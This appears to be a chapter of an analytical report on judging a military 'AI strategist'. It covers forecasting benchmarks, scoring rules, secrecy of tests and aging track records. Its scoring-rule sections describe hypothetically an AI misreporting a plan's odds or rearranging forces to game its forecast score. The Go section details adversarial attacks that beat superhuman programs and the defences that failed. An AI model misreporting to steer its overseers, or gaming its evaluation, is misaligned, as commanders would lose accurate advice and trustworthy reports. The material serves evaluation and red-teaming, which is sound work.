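AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on general questions about the news. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Cup has about fifty questions a season, such as "Will the US attack Iran?", according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. With so few questions and so many entrants, luck has a large effect on who wins. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with a company whose AI competes in these tournaments.

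Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup, also holds a more careful comparison of bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 round. Metaculus chose the ten bots that scored best on one set of questions, then compared them with ten professionals on 99 others, so that bots weren't rewarded for any luck that helped them get selected. It drew the shared questions at random and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

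When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to giving 41% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 50%. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for that summer, equivalent to 49.9% against 50%. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

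That is a tie in the sense that nobody can tell which side is better. The spring scores varied by about 18 points from question to question, so confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take around 1,650 questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

ForecastBench, another test, produced a similar result in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, partly because an AI that relies on market prices changes its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment has an interest in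 the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but *The copier line* gives its concern some support. It finds that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown. An AI strategist forecasting whether an enemy division will move on Thursday would have no market price to start from.

Results for conflict questions alone are scarce. ForecastBench generates some of its questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but the institute's July results combine them with questions about economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The Middle East study described earlier found models less reliable on politics than on logistics, but it covered only one war. The tie with professional forecasters may therefore not extend to battlefield events.

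### How well intelligence analysts forecast

Human analysts set a high baseline. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa over roughly six years. The average Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for the uncertainty of the events, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

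The analysts were underconfident. Events that they judged likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events that they judged unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that making each stated probability more extreme, such as by changing 75% to 90%, reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They had fitted the correction to the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. An AI strategist's forecasts could be corrected in the same way, even if nobody understood how the AI made them.

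A score of 0.074 doesn't show that the analysts were better than today's AI systems, because the analysts and the AI systems answered different questions. The analysts also chose what to forecast, so some of their questions may have been easy. One published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries don't start a war in any given six months. However, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

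Vague forecasts are another difficulty. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score clearly, and the average rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial marks. A human staff serving as the baseline should also state its own probabilities, because evaluators can't fairly reconstruct them from its prose. One study compared written US intelligence reports with a prediction market by having people read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports* objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions.

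Mandel and Barnes did not score forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up about 15% of the analysts' 3,881 judgments. Such forecasts matter especially to planners.

### From forecasting to choosing a plan

A forecaster can correctly predict that every proposed plan will fail without being able to think of a better one. A planner has to invent options and estimate what each would lead to, and those estimates are conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

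Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander. Suppose the enemy is weak half the time, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak enemy and 30% of the time against a strong one. If commanders attack only when scouts correctly report that the enemy is weak, the forecast "if we attack, we have a 90% chance of winning" is accurate. But a commander who relied on it and attacked without waiting for the scouts would win only 60% of the time. Alexander describes the same problem in political forecasts, where the conditions that bring a party to power may also cause what happens afterwards.

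Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because a commander uses only one plan and the forecasts for the others can't be checked. Suppose the commander must choose between a landing and a frontal attack, and always picks the plan with the higher forecast. The AI strategist's real estimates of success are 60% for the landing and 5% for the frontal attack. If it reports both honestly, the commander chooses the landing, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0% for the landing and 5% for the frontal attack, the commander chooses the frontal attack, and the AI's expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The AI gets a better score by misreporting the landing's chances and steering the commander into a defeat it can predict.

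A developer who trained AI systems on such scores, or kept only the best scorers, could end up with one that behaves this way even if it has no goal of scoring well.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2010, and Yiling Chen and colleagues extended the analysis in 2011. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises the 2011 result as showing that a scoring rule can be strictly proper here only if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. This is because a false forecast about a plan with no chance of being used need not lower the forecaster's score.

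With random choice, the remedy is to divide each score by the probability that the commander would choose that plan. Suppose the commander uses the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The AI's expected score if it is honest is

0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475 / 0.05) ≈ 0.29

The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by changing which plan is more likely. It now scores best by forecasting honestly. If it reports 0% for the landing, the landing's part of the score worsens from 0.24 to 0.6, and the total worsens to about 0.65.

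The commander would have to order the frontal attack in one campaign out of twenty, despite believing that it had only a 5% chance of success. Ordering it in one campaign out of a thousand would spare most armies, but the score for that rare choice would then be multiplied by a thousand. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. The draw also has to be binding, because the guarantee disappears if everyone knows that the commander will draw again whenever the frontal attack comes up.

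No responsible commander would choose a war plan at random. Random choice is reasonable for small decisions where the staff thinks the options are about equally good, such as which of two safe roads a supply convoy should take. In a wargame or simulation, evaluators can play every plan. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. This can test whether an AI understands the effects of its choices in Freeciv, though a real enemy may react differently.

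For real wars, a commander could ask the AI only for a recommendation and judge the AI by whether the plan succeeds. Forecasts about rejected plans would then not need scoring, but the track record would again grow slowly, one campaign at a time.

### Forecasts that the planner can influence

An AI strategist can also improve its score by making its forecasts come true. Suppose it gives a captured port a 60% chance of opening by day 5. If it moves engineers there from an airfield that the army will need later, the chance rises to 95%. Forecasting 95% then improves its expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.05, even though moving the engineers made the campaign worse. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. *Designing Markets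 for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on this problem, including "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which encourage only actions that help the person who asked for the forecast.

Evaluators can avoid most of this by having the AI forecast the outcome of a plan written by the human staff, because the AI then can't rearrange the forces. They can also give more weight to forecasts of events that the AI's own side barely controls, such as whether a neutral country will close its airspace.

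When commanders act on a warning, a useful forecast can get a bad score. For example, if the AI gives an 80% chance of an ambush on a road and the convoy takes another route in response, there is no ambush. The question should therefore include the condition "if the convoy uses the road", and evaluators should cancel it if the convoy doesn't. This avoids penalizing the AI unfairly, but leaves evaluators with a forecast they can't score.

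A forecaster can improve its average score by choosing easy questions. If an AI and a staff both average 0.20 on the same 100 hard questions, and the AI also answers 100 near-certain ones with an average of 0.01, its overall score falls to 0.105. That looks almost twice as good as the staff's score, even though the AI was no more accurate on the hard questions. Comparing them only on questions both have answered removes this advantage.

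Even when forecasters answer the same questions, a good Brier score is almost no evidence that an AI strategist takes rare disasters seriously. Suppose one crisis in a hundred leads to a nuclear strike. A forecaster who always gives this a 1% chance has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always gives it no chance averages 0.0100. It would take about 3,100 crises to detect the difference. The logarithmic score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty, but only after a strike had happened, which is too late to help.

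### A sealed-forecast protocol

A headquarters could build a useful forecasting record as follows:

1. An independent team writes more questions than it needs, spread over many unrelated conflicts and exercises, and draws the final set at random. Neither the AI's developer nor the staff has any say in the choice.
2. Each question has a date and a test that leaves little room for argument. "Will the bridge be out of action?" becomes "Will Friday's 18:00 satellite image show a gap in the roadway?"
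3. The AI and the human staff receive the same information and deadline. Each gives a probability for every question without seeing the other's answers.
4. An office outside the chain of command stores both sets of forecasts before the events and keeps them from anyone who could affect the results. If commanders need a forecast to make a decision, evaluators score it separately.
5. People who haven't seen the forecasts decide what happened. Two of them judge a sample of the same questions to show how often they disagree; Mandel and Barnes's two coders agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged.
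6. Evaluators report the average difference between the AI and the staff, with a margin of error that treats each conflict as a cluster. They show calibration separately, as well as results for enemy actions and for the staff's own operations. They also list every cancelled question. Metaculus cancelled 30 of 327 in its spring tournament.

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet also prevents the hindsight that spoils historical replays. The staff's time would probably be the main constraint, because an AI can answer hundreds of questions overnight and a staff can't. Ten questions a week might be manageable, and drawing them from separate conflicts would make each one provide more evidence.

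If the AI did better after a year or two, the commander would have good reason to trust its forecasts about similar events. That would help officers judge an opaque plan's assumptions about what the enemy is likely to do, which they can't check for themselves. The commander would still need wargames to find out whether the AI can turn good forecasts into a good plan.

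## Testing a strategist without teaching the enemy

An enemy can watch many of the tests that build an AI strategist's record. Large exercises and public wargames help the owner judge how well the AI plans, but the enemy also learns more about the AI's methods, which gives the owner a reason to run fewer tests.

The damage from a leak depends on what the enemy sees. A published win rate reveals little, while full records of the games reveal the strategist's habits. A stolen copy of the strategist is the worst leak, because the enemy can practise against it in private without limit.

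A very strong AI might seem to have little to fear from being studied. Experiments with the board game Go show otherwise.

### How a bad player beats the best Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they remove groups of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs solely to beat it. The researchers had a copy of KataGo and could see how it judged any position, but they did not use its internal settings.

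The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. A simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then attacked the corrected program and found a deeper flaw. Their new attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo was set to play at a level much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

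The attacker plays badly by normal standards and loses to amateurs. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. An AI strategist might likewise report high confidence in its plan until just before the plan fails, giving a commander little warning.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several top programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is secret. Hiding an AI strategist may therefore not protect it, because an enemy could develop an attack on a similar system it can access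 and then use it against the hidden one.

Wang and colleagues believed that nobody had exploited the flaw before, although many people had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that people first noticed the weakness in about 2020 or 2021. If so, a few people knew of a serious flaw for a year or more while KataGo's reputation kept growing.

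### Defences that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. The existing attacker won less and less often, and eventually lost all 50 games in one test. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence by training new attackers against each.

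| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift attack | 91% | 512 |
| More training of this kind (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Different ring | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | Different ring | 78% | 65,536 |

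In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. No earlier attack had worked this way. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, but another still won 42% when the defender examined 65,536. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the weaknesses they exposed.

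No defence published since then seems to have held up against attackers trained specifically to beat it. Training against a variety of opponents looks promising. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers to measure weakness, and found that players trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a limited choice of moves, so a Go program should be easier to defend than an AI that plans military campaigns.

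### OpenAI Five against the public

The Go researchers had a copy of their target, but the thousands of people who tried to beat OpenAI Five in 2019 could only play against it. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It had just beaten the world champions, but Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one such match could not show whether creative opponents would find a consistent way to win. So OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in April.

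OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of the 42 human wins. According to ONE Esports, the team won those ten games in a row, consistently using "split-pushing", which means attacking in places away from the main fight. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a run of ten wins would be practically impossible. The team may have been exceptionally good, found a weakness, or both. OpenAI had switched off the AI's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so a method that worked once could work again.

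Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, pointed out that nobody had found easy exploits in the company's Dota 2 bot like those that hand-written game bots suffer from (quoted in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*). That is evidence of strength, but the public had only four days to look for them. An enemy's general staff would have years, and would be more like the team that won ten games against the bot than the thousands that won none. An AI strategist's record should therefore show separately how it did against the opponents who had studied it most.

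### Strategies that are safe to reveal

In some games, a player can publish its whole strategy without helping the opponent. Suppose an AI strategist must land troops in the north or the south, and the enemy has one reserve to place. The landing's chance of success is:

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Land in the north | 20% | 80% |
| Land in the south | 60% | 20% |

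If the AI always lands in the north, an enemy who has watched it will put the reserve there, and the landing will succeed 20% of the time. Suppose the AI instead chooses at random, landing in the north 40% of the time and in the south 60%. Its chance of success is then

- 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44% if the reserve is in the north
- 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% if the reserve is in the south

The enemy gains nothing from knowing these percentages, provided that it must place the reserve before it sees where the fleet is going. No other strategy guarantees the AI more than 44%, which is called the *value* of the game. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its result can fall below that value against an opponent who knows it perfectly:

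exploitability = value of the game − result against the best-prepared opponent

Exploitability is 44 − 20 = 24 points for always landing in the north, and zero for the random mixture. A strategy with zero exploitability is *unexploitable*. Every *two-player zero-sum* game with a finite number of possible strategies has an unexploitable strategy. "Zero-sum" means that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

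Unexploitable strategies can still lose, as this one does 56% of the time. They also miss chances against weak opponents. If the enemy always guards the south, landing in the north succeeds 80% of the time, but the mixture still succeeds only 44% of the time. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker program trained to take advantage of weak play without doing worse against unexploitable opponents. A strategist that did this in war would have to consider that the enemy might be playing badly on purpose.

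Evaluators can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers train attackers instead, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method on Solly, an AI that plays Liar's Poker, and found that the attackers won less as Solly gained experience. An attacker may fail because the AI is sound or because the attacker is weak. Tests against a fixed set of opponents are even less informative. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they can reward brittle players.

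An idealised form of self-play training provably reaches an unexploitable strategy in two-player zero-sum games. KataGo trained by self-play, but its strategy was still exploitable.

Even the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold in war. The 44% depends on the four numbers in the table, which in a real war would be estimates. If the enemy has secretly mined the southern beaches, so that a landing there succeeds 30% of the time instead of 60% when the reserve is in the north, the enemy can hold the mixture to 26%. War also isn't zero-sum, because both sides can lose terribly, and it often involves allies and neutral countries. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still do badly if others depart from theirs.

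### When states reveal what they can do

An AI strategist's owner has to decide what to hide unless its strategy is unexploitable. Governments already face this choice with weapons and intelligence methods that may stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) studies how governments decide in long peacetime rivalries. They are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it with something similar, and if they doubt that the enemy can counter it.

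*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay by Green and Long (2017), gives two examples. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. But the United States allegedly kept secret CANOPY WING, a programme intended to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

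An AI strategist looks more like CANOPY WING, because an enemy could probably respond with little effort to what it learned about the AI. The Go attacks took much less compute to train than the systems they beat. Retraining the AI may not provide a replacement, since new versions of KataGo kept much the same weakness as the old ones.

### What the US Navy learned from Japanese exercises

In 1930 the entire Japanese fleet held manoeuvres around the Mariana Islands, while official announcements played down their size. American radio operators on Guam intercepted about 500 coded messages, according to the NSA's *Pearl Harbor Review* (2021). The decoded messages showed the scale of the exercise and that Japan had an excellent idea of what was in War Plan Orange.

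Japan changed its code that December. Lieutenant Joseph Wenger analysed the next large manoeuvres, in 1933, mainly by looking at which stations were sending messages to which. He spent six months on a 115-page report on the organisation of the Japanese fleet, and later codebreaking confirmed his account.

By listening to the exercises, the Americans also learned how to gather radio intelligence. Whitlock (1995), in *The Silent War against the Japanese Navy*, argues that without the 1930 success, the U.S. Navy's radio intelligence would probably not have been ready for the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway in 1942.

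But studying an enemy's exercises can also mislead. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (2009), for years Japan's fleet practised waiting for the Americans to cross the Pacific, and American intelligence knew this. In late 1941 Japan's carriers crossed the ocean in radio silence to attack Pearl Harbor, while American analysts in the Philippines believed the large carriers were still in Japanese home waters. The owner of an AI strategist could similarly surprise an enemy by changing the strategist's approach when war came, but would then be relying on an approach with a shorter track record.

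### Ways to reveal less

The simplest precaution is to test in secret, but this reduces the number of independent reviewers. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 96% with 15 reviewers but only 49% with three. Even secret wargames can leave out the most important details. Green and Long note that many players aren't cleared to know about the most secret weapons. One American wargamer called these weapons "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they work.

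Evaluators can also avoid scenarios that resemble the real war plans. A navy that expects to defend one island could test its AI on an invented one with different distances and ports. But if scores in the two scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, scores in the invented one explain only a quarter of the variation in scores in the real one. An invented scenario also hides the war plan better than it hides the AI's habits, which an enemy could exploit as the ring attack did.

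Randomising the AI's choices makes it harder to predict but also harder to score. If it lands in the north 40% of the time, 47 wargames will include only about 19 northern landings. Evaluators who know the AI's probabilities can correct for some of the luck that randomising adds, as AIVAT does in poker. Commanders would also have to follow whichever plan was drawn at random. In the landing example, this doesn't reduce the chance of success against an enemy who plays well, because both landings then have the same 44% chance, but officers might not believe that.

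An owner could hold back the AI's best methods, or test an older version in public. But the track record would then come from a weaker system, and the stronger one might have flaws of its own. Holmes (2020) warns in *Article Review 145* that a weapon kept completely secret tends to disappoint in action if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

Hiring people to attack the AI before an enemy can is probably the way to get the most evidence while revealing the least. They should get a copy to experiment on, since an enemy might steal or imitate one. They also need a large computing budget. Most of the successful attacks on superhuman Go programs took between 5% and 26% of the computing used to train the target, so a team with much less might find only the easiest flaws. Methods such as MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, search for situations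 in which an AI blunders, and this may take less computing than training an opponent.

After each repair, the attackers should start again with new methods, because defending against a known attack is easy. Their findings also need to be kept secret, since Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records alone.

### Whether one more visible test is worth it

Suppose a staff's plans would win 60% of the time, and the AI's plans are equally likely to have a win rate of 75% or 45%. The AI's average is also 60%, so the government has no reason to prefer the staff or the AI. It can hold an exercise that has an 80% chance of correctly identifying the AI as good or poor, but the enemy will watch it.

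If the AI passes, its expected win rate rises to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 45% = 69%, and the government uses it. If the AI fails, the government uses the staff, who win 60% of the time. The AI is equally likely to pass or fail, so the exercise raises the expected win rate from 60% to 64.5%.

Now suppose that what the enemy learns from the exercise lowers the AI's win rate. Because the government uses the AI only half the time, a 9-point drop would lower the government's average win rate by 4.5 points and cancel the benefit of the exercise. The exercise is worth holding if the government expects the AI's win rate to drop by less than 9 points.

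The answer changes if the AI has already passed an equally good test in secret. Its expected win rate before the exercise is then 69%. Failing the exercise would bring that back to 60%, the same as the staff's, so no result would give the government a reason to change its choice. The exercise would provide no useful evidence to offset anything the enemy learned from it.

These figures don't account for repairs to the strategist. An exercise is worth more if it exposes a flaw the developer can fix, and much less if it gives the enemy enough data to build its own copy of the strategist.

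### The case for a visible record

A visible test can also prevent a war. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war, and an AI tested in secret would win 69% of the time. The chance of fighting a war and losing it is 0.10 × 0.31, or 3.1%. If a public record reduced the chance of war to 7% and the win rate to 60%, that chance would fall to 0.07 × 0.40, or 2.8%.

The enemy has to believe the record, and Green and Long note that a government that merely claims to have a secret capability will probably not be believed. A government can sometimes show that something works without showing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. Holmes similarly recommends separating what a weapon can do from its technical details. For an AI strategist, this might mean publishing win rates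 confirmed by respected outsiders while keeping the plans and game records secret. The enemy may still suspect that the owner has published only the good results.

Secrecy can also hide failure from the AI's own side. If only a few officials may see the tests, and most of them built or bought the system, they can abandon games that are going badly or explain away the results without anyone objecting. Green and Long say that the senior officials who oversee secret programmes are too busy to do so alone, and propose a single committee whose full-time staff would have broad access to those programmes. A similar office for AI strategists could examine every loss and every abandoned game without revealing them to the enemy.

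## When a record stops being valid

An AI strategist's record loses value with age, even if its owner has kept every test secret. Enemies change how they fight, new weapons change what wins wars, and developers replace the strategist with newer versions. A result from two years ago may describe how a retired version performed in an outdated kind of war.

### How the Excalibur shell stopped hitting

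Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a target. It worked well for Ukraine until Russian forces learned to jam the GPS signal. Patt testified to a congressional committee in 2024 (*Too Critical to Fail*) that 70% of the shells hit their targets at first but only 6% did after six weeks.

Other reports agree on the size of the fall but not on its speed. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments showing that over half the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but under 10% did several months later. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes a study of nearly 3,000 shells in which confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July 2023 and 6% in August. The fall therefore probably took months. The last figures are rough, because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and often nobody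 saw where the shells landed.

An evaluator who averaged all these shots would have got a hit rate that was too low for the early months and far too high for August.

The accuracy of other weapons changed differently. Air-dropped JDAM bombs began missing within weeks of their introduction in February 2023. They improved when the Americans upgraded the guidance in May, then got worse again as Russia increased its jamming. But nearly 90% of GBU-39s, which are smaller bombs, hit their targets, according to the same Ukrainian assessments.

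### Radar and submarines in the Bay of Biscay

The Battle of the Atlantic had several such reversals. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, analysed the British air patrols that hunted German submarines, or U-boats, in the Bay of Biscay in 1942 and 1943. The number of sightings was a poor guide, because it rose whenever more aircraft flew or more U-boats sailed. They corrected for both by calculating a *sweep rate*, the area that an aircraft effectively searched in an hour:

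sweep rate = (sightings × area of the bay) / (hours flown × average number of U-boats in the bay)

In the first half of 1942 the sweep rate was about 300 square miles an hour. With ten U-boats in the bay's 130,000 square miles, an aircraft would find one about every 43 hours. The Germans then fitted their U-boats with Metox, a receiver that detected British radar, and the sweep rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Early in 1943 the British introduced radar with a shorter wavelength, which Metox could not pick up. By midsummer the rate had recovered, but in the autumn it fell again.

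The second fall came before the Germans had an effective answer to the new radar. They first suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints, then blamed radiation from their own receivers. According to *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, a US Navy analysis, the U-boat command didn't work out the real cause until September 1943 and didn't get effective receivers until April 1944. In the meantime, U-boats escaped mainly by staying under water. An enemy could similarly end an AI strategist's run of success without understanding its plans.

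The Allies made the opposite mistake when some squadrons switched off the new radar, which still worked, because they believed U-boats could detect it. At earlier rates, night patrols in the bay would have made 149 contacts between October 1943 and January 1944. They made 46 sightings, and another 65 probable U-boats dived before the crews could see them. Even if German receivers caused the entire shortfall, searching with radar was still better than searching by eye.

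### Luttwak's argument

In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, the strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) argues that success in war tends to end itself. A business with a good product can grow by selling more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually pass a "culminating point of success" and collapse, because "your very victory evokes reactions". Neutral countries become worried and turn against the winner, and the defeated enemy finds allies. Successful weapons also provoke reactions. If someone invented an unbeatable anti-tank weapon, armies would stop using tanks and the weapon would have no targets.

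On this view, each victory is evidence that an AI strategist is good, but it also gives its enemies a reason to change the strategies it was good at beating. Most test opponents don't adapt in this way, because they start each game afresh.

Luttwak gives no timescale, which makes his argument hard to refute. Someone who wins for ten years may not have reached the culminating point yet. Some advantages do last a long time. Morse and Kimball found that throughout 1943 and 1944, American fighters in the Pacific shot down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. They attributed much of this to longer training. Japan had strong reasons to respond, but it could not produce experienced pilots quickly.

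Evaluators should ask what the enemy would need to counter the AI's plans. If a new radio setting would be enough, the record could expire in weeks, but if the enemy needs a new generation of pilots, the record could stay valid for years.

### How fast the fighting changes in Ukraine

*Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (Blais, 2026) puts the average time to develop a countermeasure to new technology in Ukraine at six weeks. An article from CEPA, a think tank, quotes the drone expert Samuel Bendett, who found that both sides were producing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. Patt said a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. These figures differ partly because people count different things as a countermeasure.

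A record can stop being valid within a few months, as it did recently in Ukraine. Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that Russia's jet-powered drones threatened the cheap layer of Ukraine's air defences. Nearly half of these drones got through at the start of the summer, Muchitsch (2026) reports in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*. By early December, Ukraine's General Staff was reporting a 77.4% interception rate against them.

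All these figures describe weapons and tactics, which change faster than the geography, industry and alliances that shape a campaign. The US Navy's idea of crossing the Pacific step by step was still sound years after the war games that supported it. But a plan with a sound strategy can still fail if it relies on guided shells to destroy a bridge and the shells no longer hit often enough. For each test, evaluators should list the technical assumptions the plan depended on, such as a 55% hit rate, and check every month whether they still hold.

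### Old trials from a different war

Even if no enemy responds to the AI strategist, its tests can become unrepresentative because people start using it in situations unlike those in which they trained or tested it. AI researchers call this *distribution shift*.

An AI strategist's record can stop being valid when weapons change, as they have with drones in Ukraine. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* says that drones now cause 75–85% of front-line casualties. A wargame from early 2022 might reward an AI for massing tanks near the front, where drones would now find and destroy them.

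Suppose an AI strategist wins 80% of campaigns when drones are scarce and 40% when they are plentiful. If 45 of its 50 test games had few drones, it will win about 76% of the tests, but its chance of winning a war full of drones is still 40%. Evaluators who notice the problem can look at the other five games separately, but five games are too few to tell them much about how it performs in such a war.

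### A new model is a new strategist

A record can also go out of date when developers improve the AI. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) told its AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. One project the memorandum launches, Agent Network, covers AI for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

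The order makes fast replacement possible but doesn't forbid a headquarters from keeping an older version. According to the memorandum, however, the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and officials must remove obstacles in areas that include test and evaluation. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day target with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud.

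A useful record takes far longer than 30 days to build. At ten scored forecasts a week, evaluators would have about 43 by then, a tenth of the 440 needed in the earlier example. If a new version arrived every six months, evaluators would score about 260 forecasts from each.

The department's argument for speed is reasonable, since newer models are usually better and an old record can make a system look worse than it is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the Army's first test of Maven Smart System, its AI targeting software, did not go especially well in August 2020. By 2022 the software was central to the targeting work of the corps that had tested it, so anyone still relying on the 2020 test would have rejected a useful tool.

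### What carries over between versions

A new version usually has something in common with the old one, so its predecessor's record is worth something. Suppose the win rates of successive versions typically differ by *s*, and the old version won a share *p* of its *n* tests. If evaluators have no other reason to expect the new version to be better or worse, the old record is worth about

1 / (1/*n* + *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

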